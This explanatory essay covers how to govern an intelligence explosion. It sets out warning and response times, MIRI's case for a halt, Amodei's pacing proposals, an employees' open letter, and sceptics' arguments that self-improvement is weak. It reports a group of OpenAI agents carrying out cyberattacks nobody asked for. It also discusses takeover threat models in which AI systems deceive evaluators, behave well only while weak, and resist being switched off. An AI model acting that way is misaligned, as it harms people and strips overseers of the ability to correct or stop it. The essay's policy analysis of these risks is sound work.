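# Governing an intelligence explosion: how fast AI could improve itself, how hardware affects the warning, and how institutions could respond in time

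## What an intelligence explosion is and what warning time means

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) that would follow if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems. Advances that would otherwise take years would arrive within months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who come from several universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, use almost the same definition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They think such an event is possible but that much about it is still uncertain. A 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, reported in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), used a different threshold. It asked about a feedback loop that would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five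 years, and 53% of respondents gave this at least even odds. However, the question was about technology in general, and progress in AI could speed up a great deal before progress in medicine or manufacturing did.

The difficulty for governments is mostly time. Laws, inspectorates and treaties take months or years to set up. If AI progress can speed up faster than that, a sensible rule may take effect after the events it was meant to prevent.

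### Good's argument

The term comes from the statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. From there the argument is short:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any person could.
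3. It could design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine could do the same again, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind.

Step 3 needs an argument, because a machine might beat every human designer and still be unable to improve on its own design. The philosopher David Chalmers gives one in *The Singularity* (2010). He supposes that people build a machine more intelligent than they are. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design a better machine than the best they could design. They were able to design this machine, so it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

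Even in this tidier form, the argument leaves out the size of each improvement and the time each step takes. If the first machine improves on its predecessor by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, every machine is better than the last, but the series levels off about a fifth above where it began. The same chain of improvements would be ordinary technical progress if each step took two years, but not if each took two weeks.

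Chalmers also adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning absent anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Governance is a form of active prevention, so someone can accept every step of Good's argument and still think that people could stop or slow the process.

Good wanted the machine built soon, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on it. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he did not say how to ensure that. Alan Turing had already discussed similar ideas in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and expected them to take control at some stage. The mathematician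 and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularized the word "singularity" for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that minds greater than human ones would create still greater minds on an ever shorter time scale.

Good's machine is already far ahead of everyone when the process begins. Real AI systems help with AI research long before they reach that level. The broader process, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from cases where people still do nearly all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way, and it might lead to an intelligence explosion.

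### What AI progress is made of

A current AI model is a program that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the process that sets them. In the first stage, the model reads enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts each next piece. After every prediction, computers adjust the numbers slightly to improve later ones. In later stages, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming, and training reinforces whatever led to a correct answer. Training the most capable models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

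Once a model is trained, the company can copy the finished numbers onto as many machines as it likes, and each copy can work on a different task. Hastings-Woodhouse puts the computing power needed for training at about 100 to 1,000 times that needed for running the model. The ratio is rough, because the computing power needed to run a model depends on how long it works, but it is why the hardware that trained one model can then run a great many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's do, a single leading company could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

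In AI, "compute" means both the hardware and the number of operations it carries out. More compute generally allows a more capable model, whether a company buys more chips, buys better ones or uses them for longer. Companies can also improve models through algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that need less compute for the same result. This includes better training procedures, better data and more efficient ways of running a finished model.

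Gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply. Suppose a company doubles its stock of chips in a year, while its researchers find methods that reach any given capability with a third of the operations. The company can now do what would have taken six times its original compute with last year's methods. Its effective compute, which is its physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, has grown sixfold. If it had bought no chips, its effective compute would still have tripled. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the actual doubling time of effective training compute at about three months, or roughly sixteenfold growth in a year.

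The same multiplication applies to AI systems that do research. Ord sets out the usual way of modelling this, in which the total amount of AI labour equals the compute available for it times the efficiency with which the AI uses that compute:

AI labour = compute × efficiency

Unlike human research teams, AI systems that do research could double their own numbers through their discoveries. If they find a way to run on half the computing power, twice as many can run on the same chips the next day.

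AI could speed up its own progress through three loops, which Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes by what the AI improves:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and code, which go into a better AI.
- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the design and research work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. The same number of factories then turns out better chips.
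- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, down to mining the raw materials.

The software loop raises effective compute through algorithmic progress, and the two chip loops raise it through hardware. Training a new model takes months, while building a factory takes years. Mainly for this reason, most of the recent debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code are enough even if the stock of chips stays fixed. If the software loop is too weak for that, Forethought's analysis still allows for a more gradual explosion that needs two of the loops, or all three.

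### Warning time and response time

Two lengths of time decide whether a government, a company or a group of states could do anything about an intelligence explosion.

Warning time runs from the first evidence good enough to justify action to the last moment when action can still work. Response time runs from that same evidence to the moment a measure takes effect. A measure can work only if its response time is shorter than the warning time.

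For example, the test could be applied to a hypothetical waiting period, a required delay before a company may use a new AI model to help develop the next one.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | First signal: outside assessors confirm that one company's AI systems finish in a week research that used to take its staff a month |
| 6 | Decision: the legislature passes a law that requires a waiting period |
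| 13 | Measure in force: inspectors have access to the companies, and the companies comply |
| 18 | Point of no return: AI systems run the research so fast, and people understand so little of it, that nobody could enforce a delay any more |

Warning time is 18 months and response time is 13, so the law takes effect with five months to spare. Now suppose that progress after the signal is twice as fast and the point of no return falls in month 9. The law still takes 13 months, so it comes four months too late. If the legislature had instead passed it years earlier, to apply automatically once assessors confirmed such a signal, the only remaining step would be to put inspectors in place. If that took seven months, the law would be in force two months before the point of no return, even on the faster path. Chan and colleagues recommend this kind of preparation because they expect progress during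 an explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and they note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish.

Response time starts when the evidence exists and ends when a measure takes effect, which may be later than the decision to adopt it. In the example, the legislature acts in month 6, well before month 9, but it still fails on the faster path because the law can't delay anything without inspectors. If the company's own staff had seen the signal and told nobody for four months, those months would also count as response time, even though they brought no measure any closer.

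The test is hard to apply in practice. Governments must judge how much evidence is enough to act on, and one that acts on weaker signs gets more warning time but also more false alarms. The latest time to act also differs between measures. A duty to report incidents may be useless once people can no longer understand the research, while cutting the power to a data centre might still work for a while. Nobody can know the date of the point of no return in advance, so any figure for warning time is an estimate. Officials can at least find out their own response time by rehearsing.

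Passing the test is also no guarantee. A timely law can be badly drafted, or companies may evade it.

The amount of warning depends partly on how an explosion starts. Vinge thought that the triggering event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". Hastings-Woodhouse likewise describes a distinct threshold that developers could cross without noticing, after which people could not regain control if they lost it. If that is right, useful evidence has to come from before the threshold, when there may be little to see. Hastings-Woodhouse also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks a gradual start is more likely, with AI becoming steadily more useful for AI research. In that case, the early improvements would provide warning.

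### A late explosion can be fast

When an intelligence explosion might begin and how fast it would go are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Chalmers uses separate time terms for them in the premises of the argument: human-level AI will come "before long", and each further step, to AI beyond the most intelligent human and then to AI far beyond that, will come "soon after". In 2010, he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it not unreasonable to expect the later steps to follow within years. His guesses therefore describe a late but fairly fast explosion. Forethought describes a more gradual scenario, in which all three loops are needed and progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 before eventually becoming extremely fast. A slow start like this could still come early.

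A forecast that is wrong about when an intelligence explosion will begin is therefore not evidence about how fast it would proceed. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open.

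The date an intelligence explosion begins sets how many years institutions have to prepare before any signal appears, while its speed largely determines the warning time after that. An explosion that began in 2045 would leave almost two decades to write laws and train inspectors. If it then finished in three months, any measures not ready by 2045 would probably be of no use.

### AI's part in AI research in late 2026

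AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, while people still choose most of the problems and judge the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them). By May 2026 the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Across research and development as a whole, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to later Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues. OpenAI and Google also report AI assistance in nearly all their technical work. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks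 from the company's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days, and Anthropic wrote in June of a system that designs its own successor without human help, "We are not there yet". Overall progress has also sped up less than the volume of code might suggest. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in a July note that research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, so researchers can work more than twice as fast while the overall gain stays "well short of" a doubling, in Anthropic's words.

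## The case for stopping AI research and the case for slowing it

People who think an intelligence explosion could be fast hold two main views about what to do. Some want companies to stop work on more capable AI until somebody can show how to build it safely. Others want the work to continue at a deliberately limited speed, which they call pacing. Neither group thinks companies have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved it well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) took the statement as a sign of growing agreement within the industry.

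The two camps disagree partly about warning time. Supporters of slowing expect useful evidence to arrive while people can still act on it, and want to lengthen that period. Supporters of stopping doubt the evidence will come in time, or think the safety work will take far longer than any plausible warning period.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Good's argument left open how much each machine would improve on the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky took up that question at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that now argues for a halt. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked how much an AI system gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment.

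A nuclear chain reaction is a simpler feedback process than AI self-improvement. In December 1942, physicists under Enrico Fermi ran the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Fermi's pile ran at 1.0006 and doubled in intensity every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If k had reached 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain per generation would have been the same, but the generation time, which is how long one cycle takes, would have been far shorter. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, or 14 doublings, before he shut it down. At the faster rate, 14 doublings would have taken less than a second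 and a half.

Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor to sort three views of AI:

- **k below 1, a fizzle.** Each further step in ability costs many times more work than the last. An AI that reinvests its gains soon gets almost nothing back.
- **k slightly above 1, a combustion.** AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries. Growth speeds up gradually, and people have some chance to react.
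- **k well above 1 with quick reinvestment, an explosion.** The AI improves its own software, or obtains more existing hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

He defends the idea of an intelligence explosion. His main evidence is human evolution, which does not seem to have taken ten times as long for each further gain in intelligence. Natural selection is also a crude process, yet it produced large gains. Farming, science and computers then brought enormous benefits, but people could not use those benefits to enlarge their brains or rewrite how their brains work. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. He sees no reason why further improvement should suddenly become hard just above the human level, since people are poor at many mental tasks that machines do easily.

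He also explains why an AI would work on software first. An investment that returns 1.001-fold every hour, with the gains reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, while one that returns 100-fold in a year grows far less. Small software gains made every hour can therefore beat a huge hardware gain that takes a year, at least until the software gains run out.

The fossil evidence only weakly supports this. Yudkowsky admits that the history is hard to quantify and calls one of his own summaries of it "incredibly oversimplified". He also grants that the difficulty curves for evolution and AI engineering almost certainly differ. He is unsure how long the stage before superintelligence would last, and says it might be years or seconds.

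The paper does not argue for a ban, either. Yudkowsky deliberately sets aside whether a monitoring regime could prevent an explosion, and he says that a very fast one need not be bad. At the time he thought that people could, with great difficulty, design an AI with good goals that stayed stable as it improved itself. But he concluded that strategies that depend on reacting to AI systems and restraining them are unlikely to succeed in the long run. Fermi had worked out in advance when his pile would become self-sustaining, and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. An AI system might also counteract attempts to control it, which the uranium in Fermi's pile could not do.

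### Only one try

To get from a fast explosion to a halt, one also has to argue that the result would probably be disastrous. MIRI's *The Problem*, published in 2025, gives that argument for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding hardware to an AI is easier than evolving a bigger brain.
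2. A superintelligent AI will very likely behave as if it has goals. To finish a long task, a system has to notice obstacles and find ways round them, as the chess program Stockfish does within a game. This needs no human-like desires.
3. The goals will very likely be the wrong ones. Training shapes what a model does, and developers have no reliable way to check which goals it has put inside. MIRI compares natural selection, which favoured reproduction but left people with a taste for sugar and fat that modern junk food exploits.
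4. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would be lethal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and with nobody able to change the goal or switch the system off.
5. Developers cannot fix this by trial and error, because many of the dangerous problems do not appear in weaker, safer systems. They have to succeed on what MIRI calls the "first critical try".

MIRI concludes that extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt AI development. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response.

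The fifth premise matters most here, because a slowdown is worth much more if people can learn from failures along the way. Yudkowsky defends the premise in a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which engineers had designed to receive new software by radio in case of trouble. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not correct the mistake. Yudkowsky does not deny that engineers learn from earlier missions and tests, but he argues that a test everyone survives differs from the real event in the respect that matters, because the weaker AI could not have won if it had turned against people.

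MIRI's argument also implies that there might be no warning time. The first AI systems that try to deceive their evaluators will be bad at it, so evaluators will catch some of them, and observers may conclude that the problem is manageable. Later systems would be better at hiding. If so, the most convincing evidence might come only when it is too late to act on it.

Many researchers accept that there will be a first critical try but don't think it settles the matter. In the comments on *The Problem* at LessWrong, an online forum, a defender compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, people must eventually apply what they learned from a harmless baby to an adult that could burn the city down. A critic answered that lessons often carry over, just as a machine that works in America usually works in Australia, so MIRI needs to show what in particular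 would make them fail. The critic agreed that one such case would be an AI that behaves well only while it is weak. The discussion also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but rejects the idea that they can learn nothing from experiments beforehand.

The defender then gave a rough example in which two dozen things change between the safe systems and the dangerous one. Researchers might see early signs of 12 and anticipate another six, which would still leave six surprises. The critic thought a gradual path would help a great deal, and estimated that three years with AI of roughly human ability before anything far beyond it would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Neither side based its numbers on measurements. The dragon analogy shows that some risk remains however slow the growth, but not whether that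 risk is 5% or 90%.

### Slower driving in fog

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström criticized the proposal by comparing the situation to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in dense fog, with no idea where the edge is. He wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow down to about 50 km/h, when the driver has to stop.

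Amodei then published a second essay, which proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for much stronger models and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that his earlier figure should have been 85 km/h. If six more generations of models separate the start of an explosion from the point of no return, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and he thinks there may be fewer than six. In November he had already called for pulling the emergency brakes "pretty much immediately", in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026).

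The fog comparison is persuasive, but whether slowing down helps depends on how far the driver can see. A car at 50 km/h travels 44% less distance before the driver reacts than a car at 90 km/h, and then needs roughly 70% less distance to brake. Slowing down may save everyone in the car if the driver can see 40 metres ahead, but it only postpones the fall if the driver can see nothing. Häggström assumes almost no visibility, while supporters of pacing think tests and inspections can provide some.

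The AI Futures Project, which forecasts and plans for advanced AI, supports a similar objection with a model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes waiting periods but finds the proposed ones too short. Even under the generous assumptions that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, the group's model gives a median delay of only about two months to the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work, with wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

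The group therefore wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Governments would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This position is more conditional than MIRI's or Häggström's because it includes a plan for what to do if stopping fails.

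### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026), and 1,224 a day later. The signatories write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They argue that nobody can predict how much this would speed up AI progress, but that capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, so society may need the option to gain time. They add that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

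The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, sees this as the main reason so many people could sign. The statements he collected support this, since three signatories from OpenAI could support the same preparations despite their different views on slowing down. Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The third opposed stopping altogether.

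The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and several other senior scientists, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. About 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed, according to a count that used LinkedIn figures for staff numbers. The others may have disagreed or never considered signing, so these shares are little evidence of their views.

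Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was far too mild. He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He also saw little use in "security measures" once AI systems were seriously improving themselves, but he welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time.

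Events that July had made the question more concrete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world might have to pace AI so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei went further than the letter and called for a slowdown now. He had long tried to find a middle way. He thought that if careful companies didn't build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian states would get it first, but that building it too fast was reckless. Two things convinced him that extra safety work at the current speed was no longer enough.

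Amodei points to two developments. The first is that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a large group of AI agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The damage was small, but Amodei reasons that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic harm, and he fears that such agents could be 6 to 12 months away. He says similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

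Amodei proposes that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm they have done so, without halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order: outside evaluators get employee-like access, companies in democratic countries agree on limits with government support, and democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access at once, without waiting for its competitors.

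The proposal is worthwhile only if people can use the extra time. Amodei argues that they could not have done so in 2023, because the models of that year could not act coherently on their own in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying the alignment of advanced AI on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies spend that time on alignment.

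A month may also be worth more now because AI agents can speed up safety research. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who once thought a slowdown pointless but changed his mind after seeing how much agents helped the best safety researchers work faster. The commentator now thinks an extra six months might decide the outcome.

Amodei's reply about 2023 covers only technical research. Response time also depends on laws, inspectors and agreements, and governments could have started on those in 2023 without a model worth studying. They might not have done so, since they had much less evidence to act on. The argument that researchers can learn useful lessons from today's models also conflicts with MIRI's fifth premise. MIRI accepts that researchers can learn something from them, but doubts that the lessons will hold for a system that no longer needs to behave well.

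### Preparing before the evidence arrives

Chan and colleagues make a more cautious argument that doesn't depend on an explosion being likely. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. Based on evidence they call preliminary and sometimes mixed, they conclude that this could set off an explosion. They think it could bring medical cures and other benefits years early but would make three dangers worse.

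Capabilities could grow faster than society adapts. For example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, distribute and administer a vaccine. People could also lose control of AI as they do less of the research, because they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. An explosion could also erode checks on power, because courts, rival states and competing companies can't restrain an actor that vastly outthinks them. A rival state that feared falling behind might strike first.

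Chan and colleagues give reasons why all of this is uncertain. AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would leave more time to respond. Physical experiments and supply chains could slow other technologies, and AI could speed up safety research too.

They argue that governments should do three things now. First, governments should track how far companies have automated their research, because companies use their newest systems internally first and outsiders may not see the change. Second, they should develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, such as conditions that a company must meet before it continues and tools for checking that everyone complies. Third, they should prepare to adapt, with emergency plans for job losses or loss of control, better medical defences, and legal safeguards on how governments themselves use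 AI.

Governments would prepare these measures in advance, like the law passed years early in the waiting-period example, and activate them as evidence about benefits and risks emerges. Visibility would also make warning time start earlier, and pacing would lengthen it by delaying the point of no return. A government can do much of the preparation without first deciding whether Amodei or Yudkowsky is right.

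But somebody still has to decide what evidence is enough to activate a measure, and a company that expects the measure to hurt it will dispute the evidence. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. If MIRI is right that later systems will hide their faults, a plan that waits for evidence of those faults would never start. It would do better to rely on signs that an AI system can't conceal as easily, such as the pace of its developers' research.

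### Where the camps part

Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety work would take. Amodei hopes a year or two would accomplish a great deal. Lifland doubts that this is enough time to learn, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI, even if AI systems help with the research. Part of the disagreement is about the goal. If a slowdown cut the risk from 20% to 5%, it would have reduced the risk greatly, but few people would call 5% very small, so both men could be right about what two years would achieve. However, Amodei wrote in his second essay that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and they do disagree about that claim.

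The answer also affects people's views on a complete stop. The defender of MIRI's argument on LessWrong conceded that if a couple more years were enough to find a solution, the world might be able to gain them by less drastic means than a worldwide shutdown. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

How long the work takes largely determines whether one country can act alone. If the United States needs less time than its lead over China, it can slow its own companies and still stay ahead. Lifland thinks the work requires many years, far more than the lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He reads Amodei's second essay as implying that a domestic slowdown might be enough, though he notes Amodei never says so. The September essay does make global coordination its third step, but it warns that compliance would be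 hard to verify.

They also disagree about whether a pause is possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build AI first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Anthropic had argued in June that one company stopping alone would mainly change who leads. Quartz (2026) reported the company's view that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

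Häggström rejects this reasoning on moral grounds. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He and other critics want OpenAI and Anthropic to stop unilaterally and use the decision to raise awareness. This could work even if competitors didn't stop at the same time, but only if the example changed what governments and the public were willing to do. Otherwise, the company that stopped would lose its influence over the technology while the others carried on. No leading company has tried this, so there is no direct evidence about which outcome would follow.

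## The case that progress will stay slow enough for existing institutions

People who want to stop or slow AI research think AI progress could soon become too fast for governments to keep up. If they are wrong, ordinary laws, courts and regulators would have time to deal with AI, as they did with earlier technologies, and nobody would need special rules for an intelligence explosion.

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that forecasts of superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about its speed and scale. Most informed doubters accept much of the first claim but dispute the speed. Some expect no runaway growth in AI capability. Others expect capability to grow quickly while society changes at the pace of people and organisations. Still others think change will eventually be very fast, but that weaker AI systems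 will give plenty of warning first. Any of these views could be right even if the others are wrong, and different evidence bears on each.

### A loop that may be too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates from the available data that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. If the strength needed to sustain it is 1, as with k in Fermi's pile, today's loop would be at about 0.1 to 0.2. Each improvement in AI would then lead to another that is 10 to 20% as large, and the later improvements together would add only 11 to 25% to the first.

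Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI. The company's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had led people to expect. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) also repeats figures from the first essay showing that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. At a steady rate, that is about 7% more experiments per researcher for each doubling of tokens.

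This comparison is weaker than it looks. Tokens measure how much text the models processed, not how good the work was, and researchers can learn as much from one well-chosen experiment as from ten poor ones. A shortage of chips may also have limited the number of experiments. That would support Naam's general view that research needs more than labour, but it would be little evidence of how good AI's ideas are.

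Naam also argues that longer training and longer thinking time bring steeply diminishing returns, so even steady progress takes ever more resources. Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace. If so, some of the research AI now does only keeps progress from slowing.

In his second essay, Naam argues that running millions of AI researchers at once would help a company solve many problems faster but would do much less to help it solve harder ones, where the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. The best counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Many people attribute the solution to a large swarm of agents, but it is hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed and how much came from the underlying model.

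The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expected a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Naam claimed in September that there was no sign of acceleration, and this part of his case has held up worst. Garicano and Imas do find an acceleration, though each unit of progress costs more than the last. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, advises caution about that estimate because Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before its stock-market launch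 and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

If progress kept getting faster while a company's compute and spending stayed about the same, that would be strong evidence against Naam. A single acceleration does not refute him, because even a weak feedback loop can speed up progress once.

Even if Naam is right about the loop, institutions might still struggle. He expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology" and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wrote in his introduction that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

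### Hanson's many contributors

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Hanson thought this very unlikely, because progress mostly consists of many small improvements that different people make in different fields. A project that wanted to improve everything by itself would have to outdo the rest of the world economy instead of buying most of its tools and ideas from others. Its own discoveries would also leak out. Farming and industry had each sped up economic growth enormously without any single farm or factory taking over the world.

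Hanson expected the first human-level AI to be uploaded human brains. That now looks less likely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, so *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats his position as probably less relevant. But the argument about many contributors doesn't depend on uploads.

The AI industry today fits neither man's picture very well. Lambert describes two or perhaps three laboratories that are becoming an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps the disagreements about AI risk, lists several factors that affect how widely advanced AI would spread. High fixed costs keep competitors out, but a leader's advantages spread to others if AI systems can easily exchange code and learned knowledge. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions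 was that the material might help other companies develop similar techniques. This is slight evidence for Hanson, because secrecy makes sense only if competitors could copy the techniques, although it also delays the copying. If one company kept widening its lead, mainly through improvements its own AI had made, that would be strong evidence against Hanson's argument.

Even if Hanson is right, change might still be fast. The same mapping project lists him as expecting no intelligence explosion, but an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. The law in the waiting-period example took 13 months to come into force, and an economy that doubled every month would grow about 8,000-fold in that time. Hanson gives reasons to doubt that one project would take over, but no reason to expect that parliaments would keep up.

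### Fast capability and slow organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast society changes will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on what AI can do. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Two of them made a similar case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. In fields where mistakes can kill people, adoption may lag decades behind invention.

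Kapoor and his co-authors criticise AI executives who assume that superintelligence would sweep such obstacles away. They think some of the industry's harshest critics assume the same thing, because they rely mainly on slowing capabilities to keep society safe. They also criticise people who want to protect existing professions and rules from any disruption. When a drug trial takes years, Kapoor and his co-authors want to know whether researchers could test drugs faster, for example by doing more of the testing in computer simulations.

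So they think existing institutions need serious reform, though they value them as a source of stability. They also call for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. Because they expect highly capable models to be widely available, they doubt that aligning models and restricting access can be enough. For a hospital, resilience might mean repairing vulnerable software quickly and being able to work for a week without it.

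Slow organisations are also a problem for this plan. A hospital that takes years to adopt a diagnostic system may also take years to replace its old software, while attackers can act without anyone's approval. The agents at OpenAI that carried out cyberattacks in 2026 did not have to wait for industry to adopt them. Slow adoption therefore gives governments time to deal with job losses, which happen only as employers take up AI, but much less protection against attacks.

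AI research is another exception, because it needs little outside adoption. A company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it, without persuading customers or running a clinical trial. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an intelligence explosion that begins this way, with a model a company has developed internally. The company could develop several more generations of AI before any hospital bought the first.

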